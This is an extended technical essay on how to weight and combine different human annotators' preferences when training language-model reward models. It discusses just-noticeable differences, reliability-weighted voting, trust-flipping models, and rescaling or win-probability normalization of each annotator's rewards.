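Argenziano and Gilboa raise a difficult case against their own proposal. Two people are to share two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. For one of them, a connoisseur, the bottles are many just-noticeable differences (JNDs) apart, while the other person can barely tell them apart. Counting JNDs gives the connoisseur the better bottle, which Argenziano and Gilboa admit seems unfair.

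Their explanation is that we expect the other person to be able to learn. Worse, people learn about good wine by drinking it, so the connoisseur may have a refined palate only because they are rich. Argenziano and Gilboa therefore add a second period to the model. A person's sensitivity to fine wine starts at A and rises towards A + B as they drink more of it in the first period. Society may then do best by giving the beginner some fine wine early, so that two people can appreciate it later.

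Whether this works depends on the numbers. Suppose two units of fine wine are available in each period, the connoisseur's sensitivity stays at 2, and the beginner's starts at 0 and can reach 3. Over two periods, the total number of JNDs is highest when the connoisseur drinks all the fine wine, even though the beginner could have become more sensitive than the connoisseur. If the beginner's acquired taste lasts for a third period, it becomes worth giving the beginner about two-thirds of the fine wine in the first. Argenziano and Gilboa recognise that more periods strengthen their answer, but someone who learns slowly, or can't learn at all, still gets the ordinary wine.

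Suppose a professional editor and a casual reader compare drafts of an email. The editor notices many differences in rhythm and word choice, so the editor's rewards differ more between drafts and the model learns the editor's style. If the developer fits the rewards once and then trains the model, the casual reader gains no weight by developing better taste later.

The concern about wealth may apply to annotators too. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) contrast the "one person one vote" of JND weights with the "one dollar one vote" of markets. The contrast is weaker if wealthier annotators choose more consistently, as wealthier members of the Dutch household panel did.

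### Responses that everyone shares

The Consistency assumption concerns changes to one person's bundle while everyone else's stays the same. This makes sense for wine and parking spaces, but a shared language model gives the same style of answer to everyone. If a developer trains it to write A instead of B, all three annotators are affected. Consistency would fit if the developer gave each annotator a personal model, but then there would be no need to add up their rewards.

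In a 2024 reply, Ng points out that Argenziano and Gilboa implicitly assume that nothing people share changes and that nobody cares what anyone else receives. Ng removes both conditions by amending their assumption to hold other people's utility levels fixed instead of their bundles. Under the amended assumption, if a change leaves everyone except annotator 1 exactly as satisfied as before, society should prefer it if and only if annotator 1 does. Ng says the rest of the proof needs no changes.

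The amended assumption is reasonable for shared responses, but a developer may rarely be able to apply it. Suppose annotators' utilities are weighted sums of five features of a response, as in a low-rank reward model with five basic functions. If five annotators with sufficiently different weights are all exactly as satisfied with A as with B, the two responses must have the same five features, so every other annotator is equally satisfied with both too. So in a large, varied group, no change of response can affect only one annotator. Ng's 1975 derivation has a similar problem, because it needs changes that move each person up or down by exactly one unit, in any combination.

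We could fill this gap by imagining payments to individual annotators that cancel out what they gain or lose from a new response. A payment is private, so it can make one person better or worse off without affecting the others. But pairwise choices between responses contain no information about such payments. Ng accepts that choice data are no longer sufficient once the options include shared goods, and suggests experiments and indirect comparisons. Relying on these gives up part of the appeal of Argenziano and Gilboa's result, which is that ordinary choices are enough to compare people's utilities.

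Ng also argues by analogy that if adding utilities is right for private goods, there is no evident reason it should be wrong for shared ones. This is plausible to someone who already accepts that one JND is worth the same to everybody, but it won't persuade anyone who was relying on the theorem to establish that.

### Limits on feeling and limits on reporting

Edgeworth's principle is about increments of pleasure, but annotation data show how reliably people pick one text over another. Even if the principle is correct, it justifies summing fitted rewards only if annotators who can't choose reliably between two responses also feel little difference between them.

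Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) discuss a related problem, in which someone wants as little sugar as possible in their coffee but may be unable to taste the difference between two cups. With a kitchen scale, that person could pick the one with less sugar every time. One might conclude that they were never truly indifferent and only lacked a good way to measure. Argenziano and Gilboa take no position on this, and need only the choices people make by unaided perception.

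Annotators often have tools that measure a difference more precisely than they can by eye. An annotator who prefers shorter answers might judge length by eye and pick the shorter one 75% of the time, which is a preference of one JND. With a word counter, the same annotator could pick it 99% of the time, which is a preference of 4.18 JNDs. The word counter roughly quadruples their influence over length, even though they care about length no more than before.

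Tiredness has the opposite effect. If it halves annotator 2's consistency, they pick B 63% of the time, and their preference for B, measured in JNDs, falls from one to one half. But when they use the finished model a month later, rested, they will mind getting A as much as before.

An annotator can also fail to notice a difference that will matter a great deal later. Two pieces of code may look equally good even though one contains a bug that will waste an afternoon of its user's time. If the annotator misses the bug and picks at random, their fitted gap is zero.

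Ng's own view of welfare counts against using JNDs to weight annotators whose inconsistency comes from mistakes. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, Ng (1990) separates people's preferences from their welfare, meaning their happiness. The two can differ because people may be ignorant, lack foresight, or be stressed, drunk or too lazy to get up from the television. When preferences are mistaken, Ng wants society to promote welfare instead. Someone who agrees with Ng has no reason to give an annotator less weight for misreading a response or hurrying through the last twenty pairs.

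Preferences also differ from welfare when people care about others. Ng describes a person whose preferences combine their own welfare with a fraction of everyone else's, and argues that society should count only the person's own welfare, because the total already includes everyone else's. Annotators who reject a harmful answer are often thinking of other people too, in which case their JNDs reflect how reliably they recognise harm. But the people who might be harmed usually have no reward in the sum, so leaving out the annotators' concern for them would leave them out as well.

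The distinction between feeling and reporting also affects how easily annotators can cheat. Argenziano and Gilboa argued in 2016 that JND weights are hard to manipulate, because people can pretend to notice less than they do, which lowers their weight, but can't pretend to notice more. This is true when people compare physical weights or cups of coffee, because someone who can't perceive a difference can't consistently pick the same one. But annotators can recognise a response when it comes up again, so they can increase their voting weight by always making the same choice.

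Counting just-noticeable differences (JNDs) is easiest to defend for qualities that people experience fully as they read, such as tone and style. An annotator who can't tell graceful prose from clumsy prose probably won't enjoy one much more than the other when using the model. If an annotator misses a difference in accuracy, safety or whether code works, that is much weaker evidence that the difference won't affect them.

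## Weighting annotators as judges of a shared answer

There is another reason to give consistent annotators more weight when they judge accuracy, safety or whether code works. If one response is better and the annotators are trying to work out which, the more reliable ones should count for more, just as we would trust a doctor over a passer-by about a rash. This argument holds however much anyone cares about the outcome, as long as the correct answer is the same for everybody.

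### The log-odds rule

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered people who share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the action that will achieve it, such as the three department heads who manage a firm. Suppose that exactly one of two options is correct, that neither is more likely beforehand, and that person i votes for the correct one with probability p_i. If people's errors are independent, the group is most likely to be right when it gives each vote the weight

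w_i = ln( p_i / (1 − p_i) )

and picks the option with the larger total. The reason is that a vote for A is p_i / (1 − p_i) times as probable if A is correct as it is if B is correct. Independence lets us multiply these ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Dietrich (2006), in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, derives the same weights from a weaker principle: if a change in the votes makes the chosen option more likely to be correct, the group should still choose it.

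An annotator who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 75% of the time gets 1.10. These weights equal the reward gaps in the running example, but there the 95% is how often annotator 1 picks A in repeated comparisons of the same two responses, while in the log-odds rule it is how often a person is right across different questions, and they vote only once on this one. Someone who always picks the longer response has very large fitted rewards, but their log-odds weight is zero if length is unrelated to accuracy.

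Suppose the three annotators do have accuracies of 95%, 75% and 75%. If annotator 1 votes for A and the others vote for B, the odds are 19 to 9 that A is correct, a probability of 68%. The best rule for this group is always to follow annotator 1, which is right 95% of the time, compared with 92% for a simple majority vote. If annotators 2 and 3 were each right more than about 81% of the time, their combined votes would outweigh annotator 1's and the majority rule would be best. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* derives the general conditions under which the weighted rule and the majority rule coincide.

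The rule gives a negative weight to anyone who is right less than half the time, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

Dietrich calls the independence assumption "quite radical". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people often make the same mistake because they have seen the same misleading evidence. If annotators 2 and 3 always agree because they looked up the answer on the same web page, their two votes are worth only one. The odds for A then rise from 19:9 to 19:3, a probability of 86%. Summing rewards has the same fault, since it counts a shared error once for every annotator who makes it.

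### Estimating reliability along with the reward

Developers often have no answer key for measuring annotators' accuracy. In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate error rates without one. Their method starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each annotator matches it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

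Crowd-BT applied a similar idea to pairwise comparisons in 2013. It fits one reward for everybody and a reliability q_i for each worker:

P_i(A over B) = q_i σ(Δ) + (1 − q_i) σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the shared reward gap between A and B. When one response is far better than the other, worker i picks it with probability q_i, and their vote has the log-odds weight ln(q_i / (1 − q_i)). According to Shejole and colleagues, Crowd-BT needs questions with known answers to set the initial reliabilities, while their own method does not.

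A model that includes reliability can also help decide whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) assumes that the developer already knows each teacher's b. For each new comparison, its algorithm asks the teacher whose answer is expected to improve the estimated reward most.

Recent work applies these models to language-model training. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each annotator in MultiPref, a preference dataset with several annotators. Most estimates are close to 1, but some are much lower, and those annotators' labels count for less in training.

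*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) also gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, the pair's agreement score is 0.03, against 1 for a unanimous vote. Another formula converts these scores into training weights between one half and 1, so a contested pair keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. Reducing the weight makes sense when annotators split over a difficult question of fact, but when they split over taste, the model learns less from the comparisons on which people want different things.

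### Why the plain sum is not the best estimate

When all annotators have the same utilities, the sum of their fitted rewards is (Σ b_i) × u plus a constant. With unlimited data, this sum therefore ranks responses correctly, as would a sum with any other positive weights. The weights matter only because data are limited, and the weights that result from simple summing are not the most efficient.

Suppose two annotators, with b = 3 and b = 1, each compare the same two responses n times. Their shared utility gap Δ is small, so both choose each response about half the time. Each fitted reward gap r_i then averages b_i Δ and has a variance of about 4/n. Dividing it by b_i gives an estimate of Δ with a variance of 4/(n b_i²). The most precise average of independent estimates weights each one by the inverse of its variance, which here is proportional to b_i²:

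estimate of Δ = Σ b_i² (r_i / b_i) / Σ b_i² = Σ b_i r_i / Σ b_i²

The efficient weights on the two utility estimates are therefore 9 to 1. Each reward in the plain sum is r_i = b_i × (r_i / b_i), so the sum weights the estimates only 3 to 1.

| Method | Weights on the utility estimates (b = 3 to b = 1) | Variance times n | Labels needed, relative to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient weights | 9 to 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
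| Annotator with b = 3 alone | 1 to 0 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| Plain sum | 3 to 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Equal weights | 1 to 1 | 1.11 | 2.78 |

The plain sum is much better than equal weighting, but it is less precise than the more consistent annotator's reward alone. An annotator who guesses has b = 0 and should get no weight, yet their fitted reward still adds noise to the sum.

When an annotator chooses A close to 50% of the time, their fitted reward gap is proportional to their choices for A minus their choices for B. With equal numbers of labels, summing rewards therefore counts every annotator's choices equally. The log-odds rule would instead count a choice by the annotator with b = 3 three times as much as a choice by the other annotator. Fitting one shared reward with a separate b_i for each person applies this weighting automatically. In the algorithm of Shejole and colleagues, for example,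 each choice moves the reward in proportion to the worker's b, while the information it contributes is proportional to b².

The 9 to 1 ratio applies only to small gaps. The efficient ratio for estimating Δ falls to 5.7 to 1 when the gap is 0.5 and to 2.1 to 1 when it is 1. When the gap is 2, the noisier annotator's estimate should get almost five times the weight of the consistent annotator's. Barnett and colleagues explain that this happens because a perfectly consistent teacher always picks the better option, which shows that it is better but not by how much, whereas a less consistent teacher's occasional mistakes show how close the two options are. So even for judges of a shared answer, no fixed set of weights is best for every pair, and the plain sum can give the consistent annotator too little or too much weight.

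### When dissent looks like incompetence

A shared-reward model assumes that any lasting disagreement means someone is wrong. Huang and colleagues make this assumption explicit by saying that every comparison has a "latent true preference," even on controversial or subjective topics. They add that this preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer. But their method scores annotators by how often they match it, so people who are consistently in the minority get lower scores.

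Those low scores can also reduce the minority's influence on questions where it is reliable. Suppose an annotator matches the consensus on 95% of factual prompts but only 5% of political ones. If a fifth of the prompts are political, the annotator matches the consensus 77% of the time overall, and their log-odds weight falls from 2.94 to 1.21. If half are political, the weight falls to zero, and their reliable factual judgments no longer count.

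Agreement can be a poor guide even where a correct answer exists. Most people get the Linda question wrong, so a model that starts from the majority's answers will tend to treat those who get it right as unreliable. Horter and colleagues avoid this by asking a language model how likely it is that each chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, and using a lower b for that choice if the bias is likely. Someone who avoids the error keeps a high b, even when outnumbered. They tested the method on questions with identifiable errors, so their results give little reason to use it where people want different things.

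Some models also allow b to be negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* fits one shared reward and a separate trust value between −1 and 1 for each expert. The value is positive for an expert who usually agrees with the reward, near zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who usually disagrees. A negative value reverses the expert's labels, so even a saboteur's answers can provide useful information. In simulations with three reliable experts and one who gave reversed answers, the method found the correct reward in all 200 runs, with average trust values of about 0.84 for the reliable experts and −0.84 for the other. On a simulated robot task with the same mix of experts, it succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as the best competing method.

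But flipping the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the choices alone can't show who the saboteur is. The method settles this by starting with equal trust and no reward differences, which lets the majority determine the sign. With one reliable expert and three saboteurs, it found the correct reward in none of the 200 runs.

In the running example, annotator 1's labels can be reversed even if no annotator is a saboteur. With many labels from each annotator, the initial push is towards B, because the average choice rate for A is 48.3%. The model can then match everyone's choices exactly by putting B ahead by 2.94, with trust values of −1 for annotator 1 and 0.37 for the others, so that annotator 1's firm support for A counts as the strongest evidence for B. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* warns that reversing a dissenter's labels could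 override valid preferences when people have different values.

If b can't be negative, the same data give a different result. The model must treat either annotator 1 or annotators 2 and 3 as choosing at random. Ignoring annotators 2 and 3 fits better because annotator 1's choices are much more predictable. The model therefore puts A ahead and gives the other two annotators no weight, whereas under plain summing they would reduce A's lead.

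Neither result is trustworthy here, because the annotators' choices are evidence against the shared-answer model. If the annotators were making random slips around one correct answer, each would pick it more than half the time in the long run. But Annotator 1's rate is clearly on the opposite side of 50% from the other two annotators' rates. With 100 comparisons per person at these rates, the recorded choices are more than a hundred billion times as probable under three separate rewards as under the best shared reward with non-negative b.

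Steady disagreement doesn't prove that people have different values, since someone with an outdated belief will give the same wrong answer every time. Showing annotators one another's evidence can help distinguish the two cases, because it may shrink a disagreement about facts but probably won't shrink one about tone. An annotator who dissents mainly on political prompts probably has different values, while one whose dissent is scattered across arithmetic and geography is probably making mistakes.

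### Facts, values and comparisons that involve both

Suppose that, for the question about the president of South Africa, response A names Cyril Ramaphosa and response B names Jacob Zuma. If annotator 1 votes for A and annotators 2 and 3 vote for B, a developer who knows their accuracy on similar questions should favour A at odds of 19 to 9. Annotators' preferences don't determine who is president, so giving less weight to the votes of annotators 2 and 3 is not unfair to them.

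Now suppose A is a blunt but complete answer and B is a kinder one that leaves something out. The votes are the same, but annotator 1's record on factual questions doesn't show which style annotators 2 and 3 should get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that judgements of taste may have no correct answer, and notes that philosophers dispute whether moral judgements do. If there are moral facts, the log-odds rule could in principle apply to moral questions, but a developer would still need a way to measure annotators' moral accuracy without simply rewarding agreement with the majority.

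Even on a matter of taste, an annotator can make a mistake by picking the response they would like less. But this is no reason to give noisy annotators less weight. If someone picks the response that suits them with probability p, their vote, counted as +1 or −1, averages 2p − 1 in that response's favour. For p = 95% this is 0.9, and for p = 75% it is 0.5. To count both people's preferences equally, we would have to multiply their votes by 1.11 and 2, giving the noisier person the larger weight. The log-odds rule gives the noisier person the smaller weight, because it treats each person's vote as evidence about what is right for everyone. Dividing each vote by 2p − 1 makes the total less precise and requires knowing p, but it doesn't shift the result towards the people who choose most reliably.

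The developer therefore has to decide what to estimate before choosing weights. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the central statistical challenge when annotators differ, and lists average utility, separate utilities for subgroups and personalised utilities among the possible targets. A reliability model assumes a particular target, and a better estimate of b can't show whether that target was the right one.

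Many comparisons involve both facts and values. Suppose response A bluntly gives one dose for a medicine, response B kindly gives another, and only one dose is correct. Asking which response is better mixes the question of accuracy with the question of tone. A developer can instead ask each annotator separately which dose is correct and which tone they prefer. Log-odds weights based on control questions with known answers suit the dose question but not the tone question.

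The annotators' pooled judgement about the dose can then inform what each of them would want. Suppose everyone values a correct dose at 4 and their preferred tone at 1, each on their own scale. Annotator 1 judges A's dose correct and prefers its tone, while annotators 2 and 3 favour B on both counts. With accuracies of 95%, 75% and 75%, there is a 68% chance that A has the correct dose, so A's expected advantage on dose is 4 × (0.68 − 0.32), or about 1.4, for each person. This outweighs B's advantage in tone for annotators 2 and 3, so all three should want A. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. If the developer can check the dose and correct whichever response is wrong, only the difference in tone remains, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer B again.

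## Rescaling each annotator's reward before summing

When annotators disagree about taste, a developer may want each to have about the same influence. The most direct way is to rescale their fitted rewards, dividing each one by a measure of its size before summing them. Since r_i equals b_i u_i plus a constant, the division cancels both b_i and the overall size of u_i. A rescaled reward still shows that annotator 1 cares twice as much about one difference as about another, but not whether annotator 1 cares more than annotator 2 does.

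### The procedure

The developer first chooses a reference set, for example 500 prompts with eight responses each. Each annotator's reward model scores all 4,000 responses, including those the annotator never saw.

Next, the developer centres the scores by subtracting each prompt's average from the annotator's scores for that prompt's responses. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores can include a different arbitrary constant. A reward model might score all answers to a cooking question near 40 and all answers to a legal question near −10. That difference doesn't reflect the annotator's tastes, but without centring it would inflate the measured spread.

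The developer then measures the spread s_i of each annotator's centred scores, usually as a standard deviation. If an annotator has made few choices, s_i is uncertain, and the developer can pull it towards the spread s̄ of a typical annotator:

ln s̃_i = ω_i ln s_i + (1 − ω_i) ln s̄,  with ω_i = T² / (T² + V_i)

Here T² is the variance of the logarithm of the spread between annotators, and V_i is the sampling variance of this annotator's own estimate. *PEBS* uses the same form of weight to adjust how people use a rating scale. Finally, the developer divides and adds:

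R(x, y) = Σ [ r_i(x, y) − r̄_i(x) ] / s̃_i

where r̄_i(x) is annotator i's average score for prompt x.

Each annotator's rewards have to be divided by their standard deviation, not their variance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes normalization across reward models as common practice and notes that multiplying rewards by c multiplies their variance by c². If one annotator's rewards are three times as large as another's, dividing by the variance would overcorrect and leave the first annotator with a third of the second's influence.

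Some methods rescale rewards separately within each prompt. *DARC* (2026) combines several reward models to choose among candidate answers, first subtracting each model's mean score over the candidates and dividing by its standard deviation over them. This treats every prompt as equally important to every annotator. Suppose one annotator's rewards differ by 4 between two answers about medicine and by 0.4 between two poems, while another annotator prefers the opposite response by 1 on both prompts. Rescaling within each prompt produces two ties. Dividing each annotator's rewards by a single standard deviation, measured over both prompts, gives the first annotator gaps of 2.81 and 0.28 and the second annotator gaps of 2 and 2. The first annotator then prevails on medicine and the second on poetry, which is probably better for both.

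Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call the first approach narrow and the second broad. They write mainly about how a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should weigh the theories, but they treat comparisons between people as the same formal problem. They prefer broad methods, partly because every narrow method can produce cycles. When there are only two responses to choose from, for example, every annotator's rescaled gap is the same size, so the rescaled sum is a majority vote, and pairwise majority votes can form cycles.

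### A worked example

Suppose annotator 1 values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, with a consistency parameter of 6. Annotators 2 and 3 value them at 0, 0.4 and 1, with a consistency parameter of 2. In the table, each annotator's rewards are rescaled by their range, the difference between the highest and lowest reward.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1's fitted reward | 6 | 3 | 0 |
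| Annotator 2's fitted reward | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Annotator 3's fitted reward | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| **Summed reward** | **6** | **4.6** | **4** |
| Annotator 1, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Annotator 2, rescaled | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Annotator 3, rescaled | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Rescaled sum** | **1** | **1.3** | **2** |

Plain summing picks A because annotator 1's rewards have three times the range of the others'. After rescaling, C wins. Dividing by the standard deviation also picks C.

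With three or more responses, summing rescaled rewards does more than take a majority vote, because the rewards still reflect how much each annotator likes a compromise. If one annotator values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.9 and 1, B wins with a total of 1.8, against 1 each for A and C.

The rescaled sums in the table equal the true totals of the annotators' utilities, but only because the example gives everyone a best response worth 1 and a worst worth 0. If instead all three annotators had a consistency parameter of 2, and annotator 1 valued the responses at 3, 1.5 and 0, the fitted rewards and the choices behind them would be the same. But the true totals would be 3, 2.3 and 2, so A would be the best response and rescaling would pick the worst. Plain summing is right if all annotators are equally consistent, while rescaling is right if their utilities span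 equally large ranges over the reference set.

### Range, variance and other measures of spread

Adding utilities after scaling each person's to run from 0 to 1 is an old idea, which economists call relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The main change is to the requirement that society's ranking of two options depend only on people's preferences between those two. Dhillon and Mertens drop the part that makes society ignore how intense people's preferences are. Arrow's impossibility result then no longer applies, and relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the remaining axioms.

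Other sets of axioms lead to the same rule. *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995) uses anonymity, a weak independence condition and an "Extended Pareto" axiom, under which a preference that two separate groups share is also the preference of the two groups combined. Karni and Weymark add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's axioms. It covers cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everybody else is indifferent. This leads to a sum of utilities that run from 0 to 1 only if we measure the strength of each preference as a share of the distance between that person's worst and best options, which is close to assuming that this distance matters equally for everyone.

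The range depends only on the highest and lowest values in the reference set. Suppose one annotator values four responses at 1, 0, 0 and 0, and another values them at 0, 1, 1 and 0. Both ranges are 1, so dividing by the range changes nothing, and the first three responses tie with a sum of 1 each. The standard deviations are 0.43 and 0.50, so dividing by those instead gives the first response 2.31 and the second and third 2.00 each. Rescaling by the standard deviation therefore gives more weight to the annotator who has one clear favourite than to the one who splits the responses evenly.

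Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider two further measures, the average absolute difference between two randomly chosen options and the average distance of an option from the median. The table shows how large each annotator's preferences become under each method.

| Divisor | Annotator who likes one response in four | Annotator who likes two in four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
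| Standard deviation | 2.31 | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| Mean absolute difference between two responses | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Mean absolute distance from the median | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The choice matters more in larger sets. Suppose an annotator dislikes one response in a hundred and is indifferent among the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that dislike a size of 10.05, which outweighs five annotators who like the response and who each split the hundred evenly into good and bad.

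Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend using the standard deviation with what they call the principle of equal say. Someone who gives every response the same score has no effect on the outcome, so we can measure a person's say by how far their scores lie from the nearest set of identical scores. With straight-line distance, that set gives every response the person's mean score, and the distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Giving everyone equal say then means giving everyone the same variance.

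Other definitions of distance give other answers. If we add up the absolute differences, the nearest identical score is the median, and we get the mean distance from the median. If we take only the largest difference, the nearest identical score lies halfway between the highest and the lowest, and we get the range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that the geometry doesn't determine which definition to use.

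Their second argument uses voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election. Suppose the other annotators' total lead for one response over another varies from pair to pair around zero, with a standard deviation of 10. Someone whose gaps are all of size 1 changes the winner on about 4% of pairs, and someone whose gaps are all of size 2 does so on about 8%. Equalizing the average size of annotators' gaps would give everyone the same chance of changing the winner. But the second person also gains twice as much, in rescaled units, each time they change the winner, so their expected gain is four times as large. Equalizing expected gains therefore requires equalizing the average squared gap, which is twice the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find support for both measures, but tentatively prefer the variance because it is the only one that both of their arguments support.

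They also give an example against scaling by range. Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% to a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. After both theories are scaled from 0 to 1, a single lie is as bad on the first theory as that worst outcome is on the second. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. An annotator who sorts every response into acceptable or unacceptable by one simple rule would gain influence in the same way. Their rewards differ by the full range on every pair that the rule separates, while the rewards of someone who grades responses finely differ by that much only between the few best and the few worst.

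Measures that treat liking and disliking differently are harder to defend. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli each suggested one to show that the range was an arbitrary choice. Sen's is equivalent to dividing by the distance from the worst option to the mean. If one annotator values four responses at 1, 0, 0 and 0 and another values them at 1, 1, 1 and 0, Sen's measure gives the first, who loves one response, three times the weight of the second, who hates one. Sepielli's divides by the distance from the mean to the best option, so it gives the second annotator three times the weight of the first.

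Estimation error is another reason to avoid the range. If an annotator's scores contained only random error, their expected range would be 2.8 standard deviations over eight responses and 5.0 over a hundred. Enlarging the reference set would therefore reduce noisy annotators' influence, while their standard deviations would stay about the same.

### A scale fixed during fitting

A developer can also fix the size of each reward while fitting it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, do this in a method called Bayesian Pairwise Merging. They build a personal model for each user by mixing several expert models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality. The user's choices determine the mixture. If d_t is the scaled difference between two responses on quality t, the log-odds of choosing the first are

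Σ w_t d_t / τ

The weights w_t can't be negative and must add up to one, while a separate temperature τ accounts for the noise. Because the sum fixes the scale of the weights, the choices determine both the weights and τ, provided that the comparisons vary enough. An annotator whose ratios w_t/τ are 6 and 3 gets the same weights, 0.67 and 0.33, as one whose ratios are 2 and 1, but τ is 1/9 for the first annotator and 1/3 for the second.

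The separate temperature is essential. Shen and colleagues scale the differences to at most 1, so a fixed τ of 1 would keep every choice probability between 27% and 73%. With a fixed temperature, noise can also be mistaken for a preference. Suppose an annotator cares only about clarity but chooses so noisily that a clarity difference of 3 produces log-odds of 0.5. If the weights on clarity and humour must sum to 1 and τ is fixed at 1, the best fit to such pairs gives clarity a weight of 0.17 and humour 0.83.

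Shen and colleagues tested Bayesian Pairwise Merging on personas simulated by language models. After 100 comparisons per persona, simulated judges preferred the personal models to an equal mixture in 92% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. Fitting the same choice model by maximum likelihood worked even better, and Bayesian Pairwise Merging won against it only 28%, 45% and 43% of the time on the same three tasks. These experiments tested personalization, and Shen and colleagues never sum different people's rewards.

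If a developer added up rewards with these weights, annotators' rewards would still have unequal spreads. Suppose the qualities are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 over the reference set. The reward then has a standard deviation of 1 for an annotator who cares about one quality and 0.32 for an annotator who cares equally about ten, so the first has about three times the influence. Scaling each annotator's weights so that their squares have the same sum would equalize the spreads in this case. It would also allow negative weights, for people who dislike what others value.

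If someone clicks at random, the model learns almost nothing about their weights, so its estimate stays close to the prior's equal mixture. Adding that person's rescaled reward would then give a full-sized vote to a mixture that nobody chose.

### Partial rescaling

A developer can also rescale partially by dividing each annotator's reward by s_i raised to a power α between 0 and 1, where α = 0 gives plain summing and α = 1 gives full rescaling. In the worked example, annotator 1's range is three times the others', so their relative influence is 3 to the power 1 − α, which falls from 3 at α = 0 to 1.73 at α = 0.5. A wins when α is below about 0.37, and C wins above that.

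The right power α depends on why spreads differ, which a developer can't learn from pairwise choices. If the developer assumes that consistency and the size of people's utilities are independent and log-normally distributed, α should equal consistency's share of their total variance on the log scale. That is 0.5 if the two vary equally and 0.8 if consistency has four times the variance. Choosing α = 1 amounts to assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake and only consistency varies.

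### Win probabilities in place of rewards

Poddar and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that unequal reward scales can disrupt training. They trained a single policy to serve many users, giving it an input that indicated the current user and rewarding it with that user's fitted reward. They found that large differences in scale between users made this training harder, a problem already known from training one system on several tasks. A user with larger rewards can have more effect on the policy's parameters, which all users share, even though the policy never maximizes a sum of the users' rewards for one shared response.

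Their solution replaces the reward of each outcome with its average probability of beating other outcomes:

reward of y for user i = average over z of σ( r_i(y) − r_i(z) )

where the outcomes z come from a fixed comparison set of 1,000. They tested this in two simulations. In one, a robot moved through a maze towards the place a user preferred, and in the other, a robot arm put a box where the user wanted it. In the maze, policies trained on win probabilities reached the right place more often than policies trained on unscaled rewards. Dividing by the maximum reward worked reasonably well, and about as well as win probabilities for the robot arm. Dividing by the mean reward was "catastrophic."

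Dividing by the mean is dangerous because Bradley–Terry rewards contain an arbitrary additive constant, so their mean can be close to zero or negative. Rewards of 2, 0 and −1.9 have a mean of about 0.03, and dividing by it multiplies the gaps between them by 30. Subtracting 1 from each reward leaves the preferences unchanged but makes the mean negative, so dividing by it reverses the ranking.

Poddar and colleagues also tested their method on language models, but measured only how accurately it predicted each user's choices. Multiplying a user's reward by a positive number doesn't change which response it ranks higher, so those tests don't measure the effect of scale. The evidence that scale matters comes from simulated users and simulated robots.

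Rewards limited to the same interval can still differ in size. Poddar and colleagues describe win probabilities as consistently scaled across users because they always lie between 0 and 1. In the running example, however, annotator 1's win probability is 0.45 away from an even split and each of the others' is 0.25 away, so annotator 1 still has 1.8 times the influence of either, the same ratio as under pooling. In the worked example with three responses, annotator 1's win probabilities run from 2% to 98% and the others' from 21% to 82%. The ratio of their ranges falls from 3 to 1.56, which is enough for C to win, though annotator 1's range is still larger.

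Adding everyone's win probabilities ranks responses by their overall win rate, as a standard pooled reward model already does. Fitting separate rewards first therefore takes a lot of extra work to produce the ranking that pooling would give with enough data. Unlike dividing by the spread, however, adding win probabilities gives a random clicker little influence, because that person's win probabilities all stay near 50%.

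### Annotators with almost no measured preference

Dividing by a very small spread can give noise as much weight as a real preference. Suppose someone clicks at random and compares A with B 25 times. The true gap is zero, but the fitted gap has a standard error of about 0.4, so the annotator typically appears to prefer one response by about that much. Dividing by 0.4 turns this into a gap of 1, the same as everybody else's. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because after 2,500 comparisons the typical error is 0.04, and dividing by 0.04 still produces a gap of 1.

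Suppose two annotators who click at random join annotators 1, 2 and 3. After full rescaling, B leads by two votes to one among the original three. A quarter of the time, both clickers appear to prefer A, and A wins by three votes to two. Under plain summing, A leads by 0.75 among the original three, and the clickers' errors reverse that lead only about one time in ten.

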